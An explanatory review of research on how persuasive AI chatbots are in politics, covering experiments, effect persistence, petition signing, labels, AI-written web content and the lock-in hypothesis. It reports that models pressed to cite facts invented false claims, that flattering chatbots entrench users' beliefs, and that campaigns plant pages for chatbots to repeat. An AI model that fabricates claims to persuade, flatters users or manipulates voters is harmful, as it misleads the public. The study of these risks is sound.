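Slow changes in public debate are hard to detect, but researchers can measure the effect of one conversation fairly well. They ask people how much they agree with a political statement, have a randomly chosen group talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and ask everyone again. The usual measure is the percentage-point effect, which is how much more the chatbot group shifted on average than a control group, on a 0–100 scale. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a quarter of the people moved by 40 and nobody else moved.

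### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

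GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, a difference of about three points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the UK experiments were large enough to detect a fairly small difference. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much other changes added to the effect:

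| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The software that picks replies works much as Barnes predicted in 2021. The researchers recorded how much 56,283 conversations had changed people's minds, then trained a second model to predict which reply would change them most. Using this model to pick replies raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Campaigns therefore don't need the largest models, or permission from the companies that make them, to get a persuasive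 chatbot.

The small benefit from personal information matches earlier research on microtargeting. Some well-known techniques did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. One was deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic listening. Vector Political told CBS News that it had trained its texting agents to do this, so campaigns may not be using the method that works best in experiments.

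The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. It increased the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation (claim density), and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Among models trained by large developers, claim density accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between the versions tested.

More claims also meant more false ones. The researchers used a language model to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts eventually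 runs out of true ones and starts inventing others (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

The false claims may be a by-product of this pressure that adds nothing to persuasion. One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

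Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by about 16 points, or 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, but a campaign that cared only about winning would still have a reason to use it.

### Candidates in real elections

People may hold on to their choice of candidate more firmly than their opinions on policy. Lin and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly matched each person with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The median conversation took about six minutes.

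When the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Waldron writes that adverts tested in 2016 and 2020 had about a quarter of that effect. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points according to Waldron, and by 2.3 according to CBS News. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* reports that Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He added that saying how you will vote is not the same as voting that way.

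American voters were probably harder to persuade about Trump and Harris because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates, rather than because Americans are harder to persuade in general. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the same researchers found a double-digit effect on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Kalla and Broockman also use voters' prior exposure to explain why campaign contact has a weak effect late in a general election.

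Facts again accounted for much of the effect, and chatbots that could not use them were far less persuasive. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for their opponents, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed this pattern. Rand thinks the models probably reproduce a difference in the accuracy of the online material they learned from. If so, rival campaigns could give the same model the same instruction to stick to facts and still mislead the public to different degrees.

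### AI against expert humans

In their 2026 contest between AI and humans, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the humans every chance. The persuaders argued about ten UK policy questions with people who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders were:

- 132 ordinary people
- the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
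- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the questions and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation
- 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The best persuaders in the last three groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
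|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first three groups did better than the average AI conversation.

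The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote replies of 294 words on average in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. To test whether this explained its lead, the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater before each reply and write messages of about the same length. Its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also seemed more human to people, but they rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less.

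Claim density also predicted which persuaders did best, accounting for 89% of the differences in average effect across the groups of humans and versions of AI in these experiments. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped persuade people about as well as true ones.

This is good evidence that AI is more persuasive because it says more, but it does not show why saying more works. Each claim might persuade people a little. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or it might just look like a strong case. The experiment also limited length and speed together, so we can't tell which limit mattered more.

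The format may have exaggerated the AI's lead. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so no human could paste in paragraphs prepared in advance. In a spoken debate, a well-prepared human might keep up. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than any of them.

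### What remains after months

Persistence is the share of a persuasive effect that remains after a given time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of their roughly 4,000 participants on policy questions, a median of ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), a persistence of about 14%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

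Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai put the remaining share at about a third in the US election experiment.

These experiments used different models and questions, so they do not form a single forgetting curve, but together they suggest that most of the fading happens early. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, about 0.01% of it would be left after ten months, which is too little to measure.

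Some of the early loss may come from short-lived reactions rather than forgetting. A participant may give the answer the researcher seems to want, or feel persuaded by an argument for only an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that such reactions could hardly last for months. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained were real persuasion, but it is weaker evidence about the 11 points that disappeared.

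A small lasting effect could still matter if people have many such conversations, which depends on whether the effects add up.

### From opinions to actions

Democratic politics depends on what people do as well as what they think. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

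Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with non-political conversations.

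The second experiment compared eight chatbot strategies, and the ones that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. An instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signing, 16.2 points. The largest effect on signing, 23.7 points, came from a strategy that could draw on all the others, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to act. Across the eight strategies, effects on opinions and effects on signing were not significantly correlated.

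The comparison covered only eight strategies, and 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect. But opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did.

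Much of the research on AI persuasion measures only opinions, so it may be a poor guide to which chatbots will get people to write letters, donate or vote. It could also miss one way the feedback loop can work. An AI campaign could persuade thousands of sympathisers to sign a petition without changing anyone's opinion, and the officials who received it would see a change in the debate.

### Differences between models and their reputations

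In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, some people watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting immigrants without legal status pay the same lower university fees as state residents. Others talked to a chatbot that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20 percentage points on average, and the video by 13.5. These are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 0–100 scale. The chatbots also had much more time than the video to make their case, with about 600 words per conversation.

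Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22 points and Grok 4 by 19. The difference between the two chatbots was smaller than Grok 4's lead over the video. But a gap of a few points could matter in a close contest if one side has the better model. Such rankings go out of date with each new release.

Chen and colleagues told the models to rely on information, the instruction that had worked best in the UK experiments. It made no difference on average, though it helped some models slightly and reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. If claim density drives persuasion, GPT-4.1 may have responded with claims that were less relevant or harder to follow.

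A chatbot's reputation also affects how persuasive it is. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked ChatGPT to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

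People who had seen the warning kept listening, but they wrote more and argued back more, as partisans often do when they feel the other side is attacking them. A milder warning without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%. Both warnings reduced it more than a general notice that AI can be biased.

Such warnings could make chatbots less persuasive as politicians and activists accuse them of bias. Trump has called AI "woke", and some on the left have urged people to stop using ChatGPT because of political donations by people in the industry. But the warnings in the experiment made people less receptive to arguments that most academic economists accept, whether or not ChatGPT was biased. A party could use the same method to get its supporters to ignore accurate information.

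Even after the strongest warning, nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained. In debates about AI policy, critics could also truthfully warn that a chatbot's maker has a stake in the outcome. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested accusations of party bias, so it is unclear how much a warning about commercial interest would reduce the effect.

### What carries over to ordinary life

In most of these experiments, the participants were paid volunteers. In the contest with human experts, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a campaign that much attention without being paid, and those who would may already be interested in politics or friendly to the candidate. Outside an experiment, people would also hear from the other side and could stop reading at any time.

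Texting campaigns give some idea of how many people would have conversations with AI. According to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Vector Political said that 5% to 10% of recipients answer its texts and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. That would be 5 to 20 of every 1,000 recipients. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than a million voters. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every hundred voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

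A simple calculation shows how much reach matters. Suppose 5% of an electorate completes one conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, and everyone else hears nothing. Ten months later, the average shift across the whole electorate would be

0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1 point

on the 0–100 scale. With the confidence interval for the 1.9 points, the answer could be anything from about 0.02 to 0.17. If all the conversations took place the day before a vote, the average shift on that day would be about 0.6 points.

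These numbers are average shifts in agreement, not shares of the vote. An average shift of 0.1 could mean that one person in a thousand moved from complete disagreement to complete agreement, which might decide a very close referendum. It could also mean that 5% of people became slightly more enthusiastic about something they already supported, which would not change any votes.

Even 5% of voters would be difficult to reach by text. In an electorate of 10 million, that means 500,000 conversations. At Vector's overall rate of about one conversation for every 86 texts, a campaign would need to send roughly 43 million texts, more than four per voter, and people who ignored the earlier texts would probably ignore the later ones.

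Companies that make popular chatbots already have far more reach. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter NPR followed, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It responded that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but it compared the candidates by criteria he chose. A developer who wanted to influence people like Johnson could try to do so through the chatbot's answers, without having to send them anything.

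The experiments on deliberate persuasion don't measure what happens in conversations like his. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence on how people see the world, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that supports a voter's existing leaning. The voter would then become more confident without learning much. A standard measure of average opinion could miss this, because voters on the two sides would move in opposite directions.

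### Evidence from real campaigns

There is little evidence from real elections. Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran an experiment in the weeks around California's November 2024 referendums. They randomly gave voters either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital version of the guide. People with the chatbot got better at answering detailed questions and were less overconfident. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted, or on which way they said they had voted. But it was built to inform people and didn't argue for a side, so the result is little evidence of how a chatbot that does would affect voters.

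Taylor won in Wisconsin by a large margin, but her victory doesn't show that the texts helped. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the campaign sent the texts to voters it had identified as undecided. To measure their effect, the campaign would have needed a randomly chosen comparison group. If the conversations had the same lasting effect as those in the 2026 experiments, the average shift among everyone who received a text would be about 0.02 points, which is too small to detect in an election result.

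Many analysts concluded that AI-made adverts did not sway voters in the 2026 midterms. NHPR reported that most of the spending on them supported Republicans, and that many of the candidates lost. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the adverts were often too absurd to persuade anyone. One showed Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians hiding in a Trojan horse. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, could not remember any that stood out.

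This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the adverts. They may have lost for other reasons, and the adverts may have narrowed their losses. In Texas, Ken Paxton's supporters used an AI-made advert that showed John Cornyn, his rival in the Republican Senate primary, dancing with a Democrat. Paxton beat Cornyn and then lost the general election to James Talarico, whom his side had also attacked with AI-made adverts. Judging these adverts by election results would mean concluding that they worked in the primary and failed in the general election.

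Recall is not a good test of an advert either, since an advert can leave an impression of a candidate after viewers have forgotten where it came from. Viewers also cannot ask an advert questions or get 37 claims in reply, as they can with a chatbot, so even if every AI-made advert in 2026 failed, we would learn little about how persuasive chatbots are.

### Labels as a remedy

Many lawmakers want AI-made messages to carry labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels change how persuasive these messages are. Their 1,601 American participants each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.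 Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that increase, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

The comparison with unlabelled messages matters most for policy, because most proposals would leave human-written messages without a label. In that comparison, the estimated difference was only 0.1 points, with a confidence interval of about two points either way. Older people, however, were less persuaded by messages labelled as AI-written than by those labelled as human-written. The messages were about subjects on which few people have strong opinions, so labels might work differently in a bitter partisan dispute.

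Other evidence is mixed on whether people are less persuaded when they think a message comes from AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds because of it. Ballot and colleagues, who measured belief, found that a health chatbot was much less effective with an AI label than with a human one. The participants in the US, Canadian and Polish election experiments all knew they were talking to AI, and many changed their opinions anyway.

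Labels may do more to stop conversations from starting. People in an experiment have already agreed to take part, so they are unlikely to leave when they learn that their partner is a machine, but a voter who gets an unexpected text can delete it. A label could reduce a campaign's reach considerably, even if it had no effect on the people who stayed. Campaigns could easily measure this by adding a label to a random half of their first messages and comparing reply rates.

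The wording of a label probably matters too. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that telling people whose side a chatbot is on reduces its persuasiveness more than a general warning about AI does. A label that named the sponsor might therefore reduce persuasion more than one that said only "AI-generated". Voters could also use it to see when an AI company had sponsored a message about AI regulation.

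### Limits on length and speed

If AI persuades people by making more claims than a human could, lawmakers could reduce its effect by limiting how much a campaign's chatbot writes or how fast it replies. In the 2026 experiments, such limits cut AI's persuasive effect from roughly 14 points to nearly 10, a larger reduction than labels achieved in most experiments. But AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. And unlike a human debater, who can hold only one careful conversation at a time, the same software can hold thousands.

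Texting already involves some of these limits, because people expect texts to be short. Convos says its agents answer within 30 seconds, which is faster than the slowed AI but much slower than the unrestricted one. The slowed AI may therefore better represent today's campaign texts, and a legal limit might barely change them. It would affect chatbots on websites and in apps more, since these can send long replies at once.

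It would also be easy for campaigns to partly evade a word limit. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was more closely linked to the number of claims than to the number of words, so campaigns could train their chatbots to fit more claims into each sentence. If regulators limited claims instead, they would have to decide whether "crime rose by 5% in two cities" is one claim or two. A delay would be easier to check, and it could work better than the experiments suggest, because people who aren't being paid to take part might lose interest and leave.

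Requiring accuracy might have some of the same effect. If Rand is right that models start inventing things when they run out of true claims, a chatbot that had to be accurate would make fewer claims. The conspiracy experiments offer some support for this, since GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate claims. An accuracy requirement would do less to restrain a campaign with plenty of true but one-sided facts.

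All these limits have a drawback, because the long, detailed answers that help a campaign persuade people also helped others give up false beliefs. A limit on all chatbots would make it harder for voters to get full answers about a bill. A narrower rule could cover only chatbots that a campaign or interest group pays for. Regulators could enforce it against registered campaigns, which they can identify and fine, but less easily against a foreign government or an anonymous group running a small open model on its own computers.

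## Whether small effects cancel out or build up

Most of AI's persuasive effect fades within ten months, but small effects can still add up if new ones keep arriving. The total depends on how much of the change rival campaigns undo, and on how much of it reaches people again through what they read, what they write and what they ask chatbots.

### When rivals offset each other

Rival campaigns with equally persuasive AI should cancel each other out, but only if they also reach similar numbers of people. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Suppose each conversation moves a person 10 points towards the chatbot's side, and one side talks to 10% of the public while the other talks to 4%. Average opinion then moves 0.6 points towards the side with more reach. Spending on AI-made adverts in the 2026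 midterms was even more lopsided, with the great majority coming from Republican campaigns and their allies.

In some disputes, one side hardly campaigns. An electricity company that wants to end a price cap may stand to gain millions, while each household would lose a few dollars a month and so has little reason to pay for a campaign. Cheap AI could help the households more than the company, which could already afford lobbyists, but someone would still have to notice the proposal and organise a response.

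Timing matters too, because effects fade. Suppose one side's chatbot talks to a voter ten months before a referendum and the other side's chatbot talks to the same voter the day before. Based on the averages in the 2026 experiments, the first conversation would have an effect of about 2 points by the time of the vote, compared with 13 points for the second.

Even if the effects cancel out on average, the two camps move apart if people respond mostly to texts from the side they already favour. They might move closer together if people talked to the other side's chatbot. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

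Even when rival campaigns cancel out each other's effect on opinion, their side effects can add up. Suppose each side moves opinion by one point, in opposite directions, and each lowers trust in online discussion by 0.2 points. Opinion ends up where it started, but trust falls by 0.4 points in every round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect something like this in online forums, where people who suspect they are arguing with machines may stop engaging with those who disagree. Competition would make this worse, because each side would answer the other's posts with more posts, adding to the suspicion.

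### A model of leaders who shape opinion

The offsetting argument assumes that each side wants as much support as it can get. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what political leaders would want if they could pay to change public opinion. In each period, a ruling elite, which may be selfish or well-meaning, prefers one of two policies and needs a majority to adopt it. Its preference depends on events, so it may want the opposite policy in the next period. The cost of changing opinion rises faster than the size of the change, so a 20-point shift costs more than twice as much as a 10-point shift.

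A single elite that always stays in power either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. When the public is divided 50–50, the elite needs to persuade almost nobody to get a majority for either policy, so it can change policy more easily later. Even leaders with 80% support for today's policy may pay to reduce that support, because they might need to reverse the policy. They move opinion further towards an even split as persuasion gets cheaper, and have less reason to move it at all if they are confident they will want the same policy later.

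The result changes when two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. An even split is now a risk, because the rival can win a majority for its own policy just as cheaply. The elite in power may therefore push opinion so far to one side that its rival will not pay to reverse it. In the two-period version of the model, this point lies a distance Δ from an even split, where Δ is the shift that costs exactly as much as the preferred policy is worth:

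c(Δ) = H

Here c is the cost of a shift and H is the value of getting the policy. If the cost is k times the square of the shift, then Δ = √(H/k). With H = 1 and k = 40, Δ is about 0.16, so 66% support for a policy is enough to deter the rival. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, so that k = 10, deterring the rival takes 82% support. Once k falls below 4, even unanimous support would not deter the rival, and the elite in power does better with an even split that it can exploit on its next turn. Cheaper persuasion could make the public more united up to a point and more divided after that. This fits Kunievsky's computer solutions for a long series of turns, in which leaders often leave opinion alone when persuasion is expensive and both pull it towards an even split when persuasion is cheap.

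The model is useful mainly because it shows that opinion can shift even when elites compete. Several of its assumptions are hard to reconcile with real politics. Only the elite in power can move opinion, so the two sides never try to persuade the public at the same time, which is when their effects are most likely to cancel out. The model also assumes that opinion stays where leaders put it, whereas most of AI's effect in the experiments wore off. If opinion drifts back, dividing the public gives leaders less insurance, and uniting it does less to block their rivals. Polarisation in the model means only an even split on one question, which leaves out hostility between the camps. The single-elite model also sometimes predicts that a government will spend resources to weaken support for its own policy, and it is hard to think of one that has done so.

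### How much online text AI now writes

A change in opinion could also last without anyone paying to maintain it if public debate kept exposing people to the new opinion. Online text is the broadest route, because people read it, chatbots search it and developers train new models on it.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by the end of that period. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

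*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), puts the figure much lower, at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for their errors, including the AI-written pages they miss. Estimates therefore depend heavily on how good the detectors are. AI text is far more common on new pages than on old ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

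Much of this text has nothing to do with politics. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the sites with the fewest important links to them accounted for about four-fifths of the growth. These include the sites of hair salons, dog walkers and roofing contractors, whose AI-written descriptions of their services are unlikely to change anyone's view of immigration. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. It was also lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

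404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports on how much AI text people actually see. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past. According to The Decoder, AI had written 41% of the posts over 250 words on LinkedIn, 29% on X, 13% on Reddit and 10% on Substack. But humans had written 98% of the replies on Reddit, where much of the arguing takes place. Pangram's chief executive thinks the figures are too low because people who install an AI detector probably avoid AI text more than others do, though the company also benefits when people worry about AI text.

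*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier study which estimated that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. The earlier study used a different detector and covered posts of every kind, so the two figures do not reliably show a trend.

LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day (Fortune, 2026), and Reddit deletes AI-generated posts and bans accounts that spam. These measures weaken the feedback loop only if platforms can still recognise AI text as it improves. They also don't affect the many people who write posts with AI and publish them under their own names.

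### Whether the range of ideas is narrowing

If many people write with similar models, the views in circulation may become more alike. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this on English-language web pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. They converted a passage from each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the passages were. AI-written pages were 33% more similar to each other than the rest were. Pages across the whole sample also tended to be more alike in months with more AI text.

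The monthly pattern is weak evidence, because AI text increased over the whole period and anything else that changed steadily would show a similar correlation. The comparison between AI and human pages is better evidence, but people may use AI for a narrower set of subjects, such as product descriptions, which would make the pages more alike whoever wrote them. The similarity scores were also low for both groups, at 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where identical passages score 1.

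AI-written pages were also much more positive in tone. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that a large volume of positive text could drown out dissent. They found no significant link between AI text and either factual errors or uniformity of style, although with only 33 monthly samples they could have missed a modest one. In their survey of US adults, however, 83% agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing, and about 75% agreed that they came across false information more often. If people are wrong about this, they may distrust online text more than they should, and rival campaigns cannot cancel out that distrust.

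Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that commercial pressure may limit the narrowing, because companies want models that can produce new ideas for scientific research. They expect this pressure to be weak in government communications, legal work and everyday conversation, where people often prefer safe, predictable answers. Those uses include speeches, official letters and chats about the news.

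### From AI wording to people's own words and views

Expressions typical of AI writing have become more common online. Bestvater and colleagues report that words such as "delve" and "interplay" now appear on web pages more than twice as often as in early 2023, and dashes about twice as often. Most of the increase in these words came in 2023, when AI wrote only a small share of pages. Their use has grown by only about a fifth since the second half of that year. The early figures come only from pages published after ChatGPT's release, so the first sample may have been small or unusual. The increase in dashes is steadier and easier to attribute to AI.

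None of this shows that people have started to talk like chatbots, since AI wrote some of the pages. To show that, researchers would have to look at unscripted speech, such as live interviews and phone-ins, because a speaker with a prepared text may be reading out AI's words. They would also have to rule out ordinary fashion, which changed people's vocabulary long before AI. Even evidence that a politician picked up "delve" from a chatbot would not show that the chatbot had changed the politician's opinions.

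Writing assistants can affect opinions more directly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a question. The participants' own stated views moved towards that side. This could matter for the loop because the assistant changes both what people publish and what they believe. It can happen without anyone running a campaign, so there may be no opponent who notices and replies. But the researchers deliberately made their model favour one side, and an ordinary assistant would have the same effect only on questions where it does so too.

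Flattering chatbots repeat a user's own opinions back to them. In one study that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, models became less accurate when a user had shown that they believed a piece of misinformation. An assistant that remembers past conversations can reinforce a belief for months, as the user asks new questions based on what it has already confirmed and it confirms the belief again. Experiments have found that flattering chatbots can make people more extreme and more certain, though it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

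Political conversations may be especially exposed to this. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics made up a minority of chatbot use but came up more often in longer conversations, in every dataset it examined. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances both to agree with its user and to correct them. Developers can shift the balance between agreement and correction. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the incentive to please users remains.

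### Content written for chatbots to repeat

Campaigns and companies can also plant text for chatbots to find, which the Hindustan Times calls "sloptimisation". The clearest political example is the websites that posed as local newspapers during the 2026 midterms. 404 Media reports that companies promote their products on Reddit because AI search tools often draw on its posts. There is the same concern about foreign propaganda from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes in many languages.

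Planting fake pages for chatbots to find probably works best on subjects with little other coverage. Thousands of articles discuss a presidential candidate, so a few dozen fake pages would be a tiny share of what a chatbot could retrieve. But they could outnumber the articles about a first-time candidate for Congress, who may have had only a handful. Many state bills on AI get just as little coverage.

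Chatbots also often make mistakes when nobody has planted false claims. The Hindustan Times reports that when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, asked the main chatbots basic questions about the midterms, more than a quarter of the answers were inaccurate, incomplete or out of date. A wrong answer is therefore not evidence of planting. Finding a fake newspaper also doesn't show that chatbots repeated its claims or that voters believed them. To test whether chatbots repeat such a site's claims, researchers could ask them the same questions before and after it appears, and check which sources the answers rely on.

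Planted text can show up in a chatbot's answers quickly, perhaps within days, if the chatbot searches the web. It takes longer to show up through training, because developers have to train a new model first, and they may filter the text out. But once a model has learned a claim in training, taking down the website will not remove the claim from the model.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with more confidence, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the same people. This could leave the public firmly convinced of something false.

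In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps collecting evidence, all of it slightly inaccurate. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI passes their confidence on to everyone else. The outcome depends on

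(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer. If it is more than 1, early mistakes grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group settles on a wrong answer.

With 100 people, lock-in happens if both weights are above 0.1. This makes lock-in look almost certain for a chatbot with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual shrinks as a group grows. If the AI gave the whole public together no more weight than a single person, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would happen only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The theory's prediction therefore depends on a quantity that nobody has measured in real chatbots. The theory also leaves out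 conversations between people, and Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and AI's independent sources of knowledge could pull the group back towards the truth.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents held opinions taken from a Reddit forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics tested, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents converged near one extreme. But the agents were copies of a small language model, and the researchers had told them how far to trust the authority. Real people are also influenced by friends, work and newspapers, and many enjoy disagreeing.

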